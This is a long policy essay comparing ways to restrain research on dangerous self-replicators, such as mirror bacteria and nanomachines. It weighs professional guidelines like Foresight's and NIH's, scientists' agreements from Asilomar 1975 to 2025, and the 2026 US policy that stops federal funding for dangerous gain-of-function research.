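Zyvex was the first company to endorse the Guidelines. Its president, Von Ehr, praised them in the press release that announced them, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), and expected professional ethics to "compel nanotechnology developers to individually subscribe". Zyvex employed Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write the Guidelines, so its support did not show that companies that had not helped write them would endorse them. Jacobstein admitted in 2006 that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

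Dyson thought the Guidelines were "a bit too cautious" but was not worried, because the field could relax them later. Freitas and Merkle considered them much more restrictive than the bioethics principles that companies engineering biological replicators had adopted.

The Guidelines had more success in Washington. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board, testified before the House Science Committee and advised on the wording of amendments. The resulting House bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for two studies. One would determine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, how soon it might be commercial. The other, on standards for safe nanotechnology, would cover self-replicating machines, their release, and encryption. The House passed the bill in May by 405 votes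 to 19, according to NIH's summary.

Freitas and Merkle wrote that only a study of molecular self-assembly survived in the final law, but they were mistaken. In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, signed in December 2003, Congress replaced the first study but kept the second, on safety, renaming it a study of "responsible development". The law still listed self-replicating machines and their release first among the topics for that study. The National Research Council, which had to carry out both studies, reproduced the assignments in its *Statement of Task*. Congress also set an earlier deadline for the safety study. The House bill had allowed up to six years, but the final law made the study part of a review due in June 2005.

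Foresight cared a good deal about the study that Congress replaced. The new study concerned self-assembly, in which molecules fall into an orderly arrangement because of their shapes and attractions, as they do when a crystal forms. This need not involve a machine that builds anything, let alone a copy of itself. Reynolds compared the new study to asking whether integrated circuits were feasible. Mark Modzelewski, who ran an industry group called the NanoBusiness Alliance, said in remarks reproduced by Nanotechnology Now that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

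According to Foresight's summary, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly was feasible for simple devices, but that nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, because errors become more likely as complexity grows.

In response to the Guidelines, Congress ordered only a study, which placed no obligations on developers. Von Ehr had wanted agencies to require a pledge before funding advanced work, and the 2003 law would have been an obvious place for that requirement. Congress authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology at five agencies, but did not make any of it conditional on following the Guidelines.

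### Guidelines with money behind them

In 1976, the year after scientists met at Asilomar, NIH issued its Guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. The Foresight drafters called this self-regulation by the biotechnology community. Scientists had asked for rules and helped shape them, but NIH, which funded much of their work, issued the rules and made compliance a condition of its grants.

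A table in NIH (2026) comparing the current Guidelines with a proposed replacement describes the current ones as a "term and condition of award". A university that ignores them can lose its funding. Each institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH and report significant accidents and violations within thirty days, or immediately for some exposures. Local people who understand the work therefore do much of the oversight, as supporters of professional rules would want, but with the backing of a federal agency. Other US agencies also adopted the Guidelines.

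The best evidence for soft law is the Foresight drafters' report that researchers at companies that took no NIH money kept submitting their plans for review voluntarily. This suggests that people can come to follow a well-respected rule even when it does not bind them. It is weaker evidence about the least cooperative company, because one that skipped the review would not have announced it.

The NIH Guidelines also became less strict as knowledge improved. The 1976 version banned some experiments outright, but from the end of 1978 NIH relaxed the rules in steps as the feared dangers failed to appear. It could do this without waiting for a vote in Congress, which had considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. Jacobstein concludes that the Guidelines "did achieve their intended effect", but it is difficult to know how much they achieved. If most of the experiments were safe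 to begin with, there would have been no disaster under much weaker rules either.

NIH can still make small changes quickly. On 28 March 2025, it told institutions to publish the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held from 1 June, about nine weeks later, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) notice. Larger changes take longer. NIH announced a general overhaul in September 2025 and published a draft in *Request for Comment* (2026) in August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH does not seem to have issued a final policy by early December. The final policy would take effect six months after publication.

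The draft would replace rules based on a technique with rules based on hazards. It would cover laboratory work that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, or toxins and similar proteins. An experiment with a pathogen would come under the policy even if nobody had altered the pathogen's DNA. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, and the policy would apply to privately funded projects at any institution that receives NIH money.

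One or a few committee members could approve some low-risk experiments without a full meeting, which the current rules do not allow. Work with certain new agents that have no established risk classification would need approval from both NIH and the local committee, according to a summary by the CITI Program (2026), a research training provider. At least two members of each committee would still have to come from outside the institution.

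The draft also tries to encourage people to report problems. Institutions would have to notify NIH of the most serious incidents within 24 hours and publish their final incident reports. They could also report near misses confidentially, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement if nothing had escaped and nobody had been infected. Fear of punishment can keep people from reporting the small failures that precede a large one, which is perhaps the best practical argument for relying on something less punitive than criminal law.

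Local overseers need time and authority, though. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH to set clear standards for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for other research committees. A committee that relies on its university's goodwill for staff may struggle to stop a project that brings the university a large grant.

The draft leaves gaps that matter for dangerous self-replicators. Because it is limited to risks to human health, it does not cover genetically modified plants, or plant pathogens that do not make people ill. A replicator that could devastate crops without harming people might fall outside it. A mirror bacterium could cause human disease, but it might also fall outside the draft because it would not be a wild-type microbe, and a lawyer might argue that one built from scratch had not been "genetically modified".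 NIH could resolve this by adding a sentence, and it asked for comments on inadvertent gaps.

The policy would still not cover companies with no NIH funding. Fifty years after issuing the first version, NIH asked for ideas on encouraging them to comply voluntarily.

### Rules for a machine that nobody has built

The obvious objection to using the Foresight Guidelines as a model is that they have never had anything to regulate. Lewis (2009) points out that recombinant DNA already existed in 1975 and scientists had to decide how to use it safely, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was a "visionary proposal" that most scientists doubted and was still decades away. None of the work due in the next decade or so needed rules on escaped replicators. Lewis also thought that attention to the copying machinery distracted people from the harder question of how the intelligence controlling such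 systems would behave.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, whom Lewis quotes, complained in 2006 that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication even though their authors considered it unnecessary. She proposed a treaty organization with exclusive rights to produce self-replicators.

The objection is right about compliance. In 2004 any nanotechnology company could have given itself full marks for using no self-replicating machines, because no company knew how to make one. Nobody had to give up a profitable product or report a friend. So the history of the Foresight Guidelines neither supports nor refutes the claim that soft law is as effective as hard law.

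The drafters still had reasons to write the guidelines. Rules are easier to agree on before anyone has invested in breaking them, and some of the engineering could be tested in other systems. Biologists had already tried something like the vitamin rule. In the 1970s Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* for recombinant DNA work. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical supplied in the laboratory. The strain served its purpose, but it was so delicate that many researchers found it hard to grow. Developers of nanomachines would also be tempted to use something sturdier.

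The comparison with NIH is weakest when it comes to learning from experience. NIH could start with strict rules and relax them because researchers ran thousands of experiments under containment, and a mistake in any one of them would probably have done little harm. Dyson expected the Foresight Guidelines to loosen in the same way. That would be reasonable for a machine that needs a transmitter and an artificial fuel, because engineers could test it with one safeguard removed at a time. But if a replicator can live outdoors, an experiment that shows the rules are too weak might also release it.

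## The case for agreements among scientists

Professional guidelines mostly cover how to do hazardous work safely. If no way of building a replicator is safe enough, the people able to build it can agree not to. They need no statute, agency or budget for this, and researchers in different countries can sign the same statement on the same day. The case for such agreements rests on how much scientists depend on one another.

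### How colleagues restrain one another

If most of the field has publicly agreed that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, a young biologist who still wants to build one will need help from colleagues who may refuse. Only a handful of laboratories can make the mirror-image enzymes the project needs, so one of them would have to cooperate. The project also needs graduate students, who will worry about what their next employer thinks of it. Funders, journals and universities rely on outside experts to assess proposals, referee papers and write tenure letters, and in a field this small, many of those experts will have signed the agreement. The project can fail because people decline to help, even if nobody punishes the biologist.

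The agreement does not have to be unanimous to have this effect. If a third of a field has signed and an editor picks three referees at random, the chance that at least one has signed is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70 percent. If two thirds have signed, it is 96 percent. One hostile referee cannot always get a paper rejected, but a scientist faces dozens of such judgments over a career.

A public agreement also helps researchers who would prefer to hold back but fear that a rival will overtake them. A researcher who quietly drops a promising experiment may only be letting another laboratory make the discovery first. If the other laboratory has publicly made the same promise, the researcher risks much less by holding back.

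This pressure does not affect secret military laboratories, which cannot publish, and it affects companies less than universities. Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic engineering, points out that private companies had little involvement in biotechnology in 1975 and are now involved throughout the field.

### The pause of 1974

The model for these agreements began in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about a planned experiment. Berg intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Pollack, who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and shelved the experiment, although no rule forbade it.

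Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simpler way to join DNA from different sources, which made such experiments possible in many laboratories. Researchers who heard about it at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do so. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment.

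One kind of experiment would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to other viral DNA or to the small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The signers asked only that people think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

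The pause lasted about seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center to decide what should follow it. Watson had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would become law. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that an injured technician could sue, and some accounts of the meeting credit them with persuading the scientists to agree.

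The next morning the participants voted, with few dissenters, to replace the pause with precautions graded by risk. They classed experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk, and matched each class with physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. They still ruled out some experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. These provisional rules applied until NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months later.

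Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had observed the pause. This is impressive, because some of the scientists who put off the experiments could have started within weeks, and waiting gave their rivals a chance to get ahead. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because the pause covered a short list of experiments and everyone knew that a meeting within the year would probably allow most of them to resume.

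### The people who were not at Asilomar

The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications of the work. In remarks that Inf'OGM quotes, he said the research might be a prelude to engineering the planet's plants and animals and, eventually, people. The organizers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda so that the meeting could settle the question of laboratory hazards in four days.

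That spring, Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and then lifted it. Journalists attended the meeting, but the residents of university towns, who would live next to the laboratories, had no vote.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city and appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council put this into an ordinance in February 1977. This group of laypeople had learned the subject well enough to reach a sensible decision, and they were not noticeably more fearful than the scientists.

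The criticism applies more strongly to ending a pause than to starting one. Scientists who agree not to build something may deny the public a benefit, but they do not expose anyone to a new danger, as resuming the work does. An agreement about a dangerous self-replicator should therefore specify who can end it, and that group should include more than the people who want to do the experiments.

### How a research goal became a warning

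Isolated warnings about mirror life had little effect. A 1992 letter in *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from ordinary life, and advised anyone planning to make them to consider this first. According to Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025), a presentation for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, *Wired* raised a similar concern in 2010.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia to choose daring ideas for the US National Science Foundation to support, and mirror bacteria were one of their favorites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to investigators who wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to *The Biologist*. Public funders in China and Europe also supported work on mirror-image biological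 systems.

The December 2024 warning was different because it came from the people such a project would need. Its 38 authors included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. The Express Tribune reported in *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* that she had worked toward a mirror cell but gave it up in 2023, once she understood the risks. The group's co-chairs were Glass and Jack Szostak, one of its two Nobel laureates. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and plant pathologists, who knew more than the synthetic biologists about what a mirror bacterium might do once it escaped.

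According to Smith's summary, the group believed that "mirror bacteria should not be created, given current understanding", but that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. The group also asked for open research into the risks, as long as that research did not bring mirror bacteria closer to being created, and for a discussion of how to govern the technologies that might lead to them.

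The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, then a new nonprofit, worked to spread this discussion. It asked the US National Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop on mirror biology, and it organized or supported several other meetings.

The group was international, but 25 of the 38 authors that Smith lists worked at American institutions, three at institutes or universities in China, and none in Africa. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, adds that mainstream public agencies funded the early research on mirror biology, while philanthropies linked to people concerned with the far future and human extinction have been associated with the later campaign about its risks. This gives a skeptic in a barely represented country a reason to ask who set the agenda, though it does not make the warning wrong.

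### The Asilomar statement of 2025

Fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, about 300 people gathered there from 23 to 26 February 2025 for a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. They discussed pathogens, AI, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outdoors, and how people talk about biotechnology's future.

The 1975 participants voted on a single set of rules. In 2025, small groups wrote separate statements called "entreaties", which other participants could sign or ignore. An entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers to be published, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reported that this was a tenth of the attendees and that 27 entreaties passed.

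The agreement on mirror life drew nearly 100 signatures besides those of the warning's authors, far more than the minimum. Under its wording, mirror life "should not be created unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that the risks would not be severe. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a mirror organism, even if the evidence stays ambiguous for fifty years. But the wording leaves open who would judge whether a demonstration was convincing. The 1974 letter was also vague about its conditions, but it at least called for a meeting within a year, where people could argue about them.

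Critics thought the consensus had come too easily. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* objected that the summit agreed about a distant and uncertain threat but not about research on dangerous pathogens, which has already produced new human viruses that are stored in American freezers. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, said that the participants saw danger mainly in "bad actors" outside their own circle and had settled the mirror-life question before they arrived.

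Both complaints suggest that scientists find it easier to renounce work that hardly anyone is doing. That is a fair criticism of the summit as a whole, but for mirror life it is more a reason to seek signatures early, before anyone has a laboratory, patents or employees that depend on the work.

### Paris, Manchester and Singapore

The next three meetings were planned for institutions that employed one of the 38 authors: the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore.

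The Institut Pasteur held the Paris conference with the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund on 12 and 13 June 2025. It opened with a symposium for scientists, ethicists and officials. On the second day, workshops brought together nearly a hundred experts in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and bioethics, along with policymakers and funders.

According to Institut Pasteur, the experts concluded that, on current knowledge, mirror life posed unprecedented risks "regardless of the potential benefits that it could offer", and that nobody should create it. They urged research funders not to pay for attempts and called for international governance. Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the institute's ethics committee, put the conclusion more broadly: "Research to create mirror life should not be pursued." Someone could obey the Asilomar statement while working toward a mirror bacterium, as long as they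 never completed it, but Buckingham's wording rules out the attempt as well.

The Paris organizers had evidently learned from the criticism of 1975. The institute wrote that scientists could not be left to decide the matter alone and that citizens should take part. Hervé Chneiweiss, who chairs the ethics committee of the French medical research agency Inserm, called the effort the scientific community's "second major instance of self-regulation". But many scientists also wanted formal rules. The meeting report, *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025), was public by September.

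The Manchester conference, Engineering and Safeguarding Synthetic Life, followed on 17 and 18 September. It was intended for scientists, engineers, ethicists and policymakers, but anyone could register for £300, according to its Eventbrite listing, *Engineering & Safeguarding Synthetic Life*. A technical workshop covered the technologies that might lead to mirror life. The conference does not seem to have produced an agreed statement.

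Agreement was getting harder by then, because the discussion had moved from whether to build the organism to which steps toward it were acceptable. The same week, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the largest mirror enzymes, published a commentary in *Nature* on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, as *Mirror Life* (2025) noted. Zhu is not one of the 38 authors, and an agreement among the few people able to do the work has a serious gap if one of the most capable has not joined.

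Singapore was to host the last meeting in the series. National Academies (2025) listed it for early 2026, but by February the organizers had moved it to the autumn. No statement from the meeting seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The National University of Singapore's website lists a commentary published on 19 October, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by two Singapore academics, Hsu Li Yang and Eddie Tan Han Pin, but it gives their own opinion and not the conclusion of a conference.

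### UNESCO's recommendation

According to The Biologist, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium, which goes further than the Asilomar statement because institutions and governments could formally announce it.

The International Bioethics Committee started planning its report on synthetic biology from the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which UNESCO's members adopted in 2005. It drew particularly on the article about protecting the environment and the biosphere. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the committee has even less formal authority. Its 36 independent experts advise UNESCO and cannot commit any government.

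UNESCO has a stronger instrument, the formal Recommendation, which its members vote to adopt. They adopted one on the ethics of AI in 2021 and later one on neurotechnology. A Recommendation does not bind states either, but UNESCO helps them write it into their own law, and was doing so for AI in more than 80 countries, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. There seems to have been no such vote on mirror life since.

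The committee has called for a moratorium before, in October 2015, on editing human DNA in ways that children would inherit (Gènéthique, *Unesco's International Bioethics Committee calls for a moratorium on DNA editing techniques*). It warned that the alternative would "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). Three years later a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

The committee's advice is useful mainly because other bodies can adopt it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants major scientific bodies to declare a moratorium limited to research that aims to create mirror life. Fady considers that wording uncontroversial and told The Biologist in February 2026 that it was disappointing nobody had adopted it. In July, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) still described the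 moratorium as a proposal. If the wording is as uncontroversial as Fady thinks, the delay is a little worrying, because any later agreement on the intermediate steps will be much more contentious.

At the Geneva debate, someone asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only twelve had the resources to do the research and those twelve agreed on the limits. Two panelists pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and argued that countries kept complying because they all benefited. But the Protocol is a treaty that restricts trade with countries outside it, so it is better evidence that laws work than that informal agreements do.

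### What the lack of known projects shows

Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating a mirror organism had halted and no scientist still had that goal, even in the long term. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus reported knowing of no group working to create one.

The best evidence of an effect is that particular people changed their plans. Adamala gave up a research goal for which public money had recently been available. But the risks persuaded her to stop before the warning came out, and the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes other authors changing their minds after a closer discussion of the dangers. These cases show that scientists can respond to an argument, but not that pressure from colleagues can stop someone who has heard the argument and remains unconvinced.

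David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for mirror bacteria evading the immune system is not strong, because short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror cells, because their action does not depend on handedness. Nothing suggests that Perrin wants to build a mirror cell, but the agreement would face its first real test if a capable chemist who shared his view wanted to.

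The lack of known projects is also roughly what one would expect without any agreement. Mirror biology was a small field with little money, and if success is ten to thirty years away, few researchers would base a career on it. The absence of a mirror bacterium in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that the agreement works. The absence of announced projects is somewhat better evidence, because a university group would have to apply for grants and recruit students, and colleagues would hear about it. It is much weaker evidence about companies or military programs.

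In 1974, Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they could have done immediately, and their pause lasted seven months. The mirror-life signers have given up something nobody can do yet, and their promise may have to last for decades. If an agreement had a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 99 percent chance of lasting seven months but only about a 67 percent chance of lasting twenty years. The 2 percent rate is invented, and the real rate could well rise as the work gets easier. After twenty years, many of the original signers will have retired, and some of the people able to build a mirror bacterium will have been in primary school when the warning came out.

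The parts of a mirror organism are getting easier to make. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by UNU, wants responsible policy in place well before mirror life becomes feasible. According to BBC Science Focus, the board noted that laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt an organism. Most researchers making such parts don't want to create an organism, so they can continue their work without breaking any promise made so far. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors and a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, worries that "some of the key potential lines are being eroded right now", before scientists have discussed whether they want to keep them.

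## The case for restraint through research funding

Researchers who have signed no agreement and do not care what their colleagues think still need money for equipment and staff, so a funder can restrain them when guidelines and agreements do not. A funder can adopt a rule without waiting for a legislature and stop paying anyone who breaks it, a penalty that voluntary guidelines lack.

Restricting funding works best against expensive projects. A biologist might run a small experiment with leftover funds, but a mirror bacterium would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Early steps toward one have also relied on grants. A funding ban in 2019 would have prevented the National Science Foundation's award for mirror cells without making the research a crime.

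A funding ban also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as the Asilomar signers wanted. Applicants have to persuade the funder that their work deserves money, so the funder can decline if the evidence about a replicator stays ambiguous. Under a criminal law, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant broke it.

### Two days to stop, fourteen months to define

The United States has an unusually detailed rule of this kind. It began with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which President Trump issued on 5 May. The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping a virus to spread. NIH then acted faster than a legislature usually can. Two days after the order, it announced that it would accept no new applications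 for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

Defining exactly what the ban covered took much longer. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to write a new policy. The office missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would have created a board to review federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. The bill came out of committee in September 2025, but Congress had not passed it when the White House ordered a similar board the following July.

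But a president can undo such a rule quickly. Trump issued the order one day before a Biden administration policy on the same subject was due to take effect, after universities had prepared for it. Earlier administrations introduced a funding pause in 2014 and a new review framework in 2017. A future president could replace the 2026 policy just as easily, which is a serious weakness because the rule may have to last for decades.

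### Seven outcomes and a footnote

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund research on a biological agent that meets two conditions. The research has to seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it has to be capable of causing significant harm to society. The seven outcomes are:

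1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or weakening a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or preventive measures in medicine or farming, or helping it to evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
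7. creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote to the first outcome reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Without it, the definition would fit a mirror bacterium poorly, because a laboratory would build one from scratch and have no earlier, milder agent to compare it with. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that older federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, so they would have fit even worse.

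The ban covers research that "seeks" one of the outcomes, so an applicant who openly aims to create a mirror organism cannot get federal money even for a first step. A chemist who makes mirror proteins for use as drugs has no such aim. However, the drafters did not define "mirror organism" or explain how to treat a project that makes most of the parts of one for another purpose.

An applicant who thought mirror bacteria would be harmless might argue that creating them does not meet the second condition. This argument would probably fail, because the condition only requires that the research "could" cause significant harm, and the agency can refuse the grant without settling the scientific dispute.

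The policy is limited to biological agents, so it does not restrict money for self-replicating nanomachines or AI systems.

### From the application to the audit

Suppose a biologist wants a federal grant to study how a bacterium escapes immune cells. Before applying, the biologist must decide whether the project meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. A university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

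If experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the seven outcomes, the project counts as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund such work only after extra review. The university needs a review committee of at least five people who know the science and have no conflict of interest. The committee and the biologist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they also write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the forbidden category.

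The funding ban differs from ordinary biosafety rules, including NIH's draft biosafety policy, which mostly govern how researchers handle hazardous material. Under the ban, the plan is not a way to get permission for a forbidden experiment, so a better-sealed laboratory would not make a mirror bacterium eligible for a grant.

The agency next sends the proposal to an independent review body that serves the whole federal government. The body should include specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and biodefense. It has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. In a declared emergency or for national security, an agency can request an expedited review, which shortens the deadline to 30 days. The agency still makes the funding decision.

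Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. An agency that has chosen a research program and defended it to Congress is not the best judge of whether it is too dangerous, which is a good reason to have an outside body.

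The researcher still makes the first judgment, though. If the biologist answers that the project carries no such risk and the agency agrees, the review body normally won't examine it. To catch wrong answers, the body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of these negative attestations each year, but it could audit far fewer, or none. Even at 25 percent, a researcher who made one false attestation would have a 75 percent chance of escaping an audit. If the selections were independent, a researcher who made four would have about a 32 percent chance of escaping every time (0.75^4).

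After the grant begins, the biologist has to keep checking the work against the definition. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the biologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. A biologist who fails to recognize or report the change can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

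The university can lose its funding too, and this may be the strongest part of the policy. Five years without federal money could close much of a medical school, so administrators have good reason to watch their laboratories.

Agencies must also write into each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording invokes the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A technician who knows that a professor's attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to expose it, an incentive that professional guidelines don't provide.

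### Who can still do the work

How much the policy demands depends on who pays for the research and where it happens.

| Research | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | No money for dangerous gain-of-function research; outside review if the work might become it |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life sciences money | The institution must check the work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
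| Privately funded, at an institution without federal money | Nothing binding; the government "strongly" encourages equivalent checks |
| Purely computational | No prohibition unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern |

The rule in the second row closes part of an old gap. In 2022, critics questioned a Boston University experiment with a hybrid coronavirus. University officials said the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the experiment, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The university would now have to report an experiment that met either definition, but the policy would still not forbid it.

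The third row describes the drug company that John Glass worries about, which could build a mirror bacterium with its own money. Its only risk under the policy is that the government might later hold the work against it when it applied for a grant or contract. The policy's first footnote acknowledges this limit, stating that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by American entities. The executive order had asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, and an interagency group will now explore the options. For now, as the Congressional Research Service explained, the main federal controls on private work cover only the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins, leaving a gap that a criminal ban would close.

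The broad exemption for computational research lets a scientist use federal money to design a new biological agent on a computer, and the rules on gain-of-function research apply only when somebody proposes to make it. Like Freitas's exemption for simulated nanomachines, this one may help people prepare defenses. But a scientist who publishes a detailed design also makes the agent easier to produce for anyone with private money and a laboratory. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House plans to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

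### What was in force by December 2026

Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance for universities. The deadlines were 18 October and 17 November if counted from the policy's approval on 20 July, or 26 October and 25 November if counted from its public release on 28 July. All four dates had passed by early December, but no agency seems to have published its guidance, and there is no sign that the review body exists. Universities have until January 2027 to form their own committees.

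In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that the pause that began in 2025 would continue for every project it had already flagged until NIH had its own requirements in place. The government has stopped the funding, but the procedure for sorting dangerous projects from harmless ones does not seem to be in use yet.

### The paused tuberculosis projects

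NIH ordered the suspension of flagged projects in June 2025, in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025). Treatment Action Group, an American health advocacy organization, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, including at least 22 on tuberculosis. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually regard the bacterium as a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous outbreak. According to Huxiu, some of the other paused projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use a pathogen.

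NIH explained its decision in a statement that OncoDaily, a medical news site, reprinted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had listed every project that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged safe. Memoli told them to submit the full list because the executive order called for a pause on anything that could qualify. This approach is reasonable for a few weeks, when missing a dangerous experiment would be worse than delaying a harmless one, but it is much harder to defend after more than a year.

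Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he told *Science* that the possible ways of implementing the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

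The wording supports him. The policy bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm. A lenient reviewer could use the footnote to excuse almost any project with a medical purpose, while a strict one could reject routine work such as adapting a virus to infect laboratory mice, because that changes the virus's host range.

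Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She points out that researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. If the penalty for a wrong prediction could be five years of lost funding, a university's lawyers may advise against an experiment that its biologists consider safe. The American Society for Microbiology shares this concern. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

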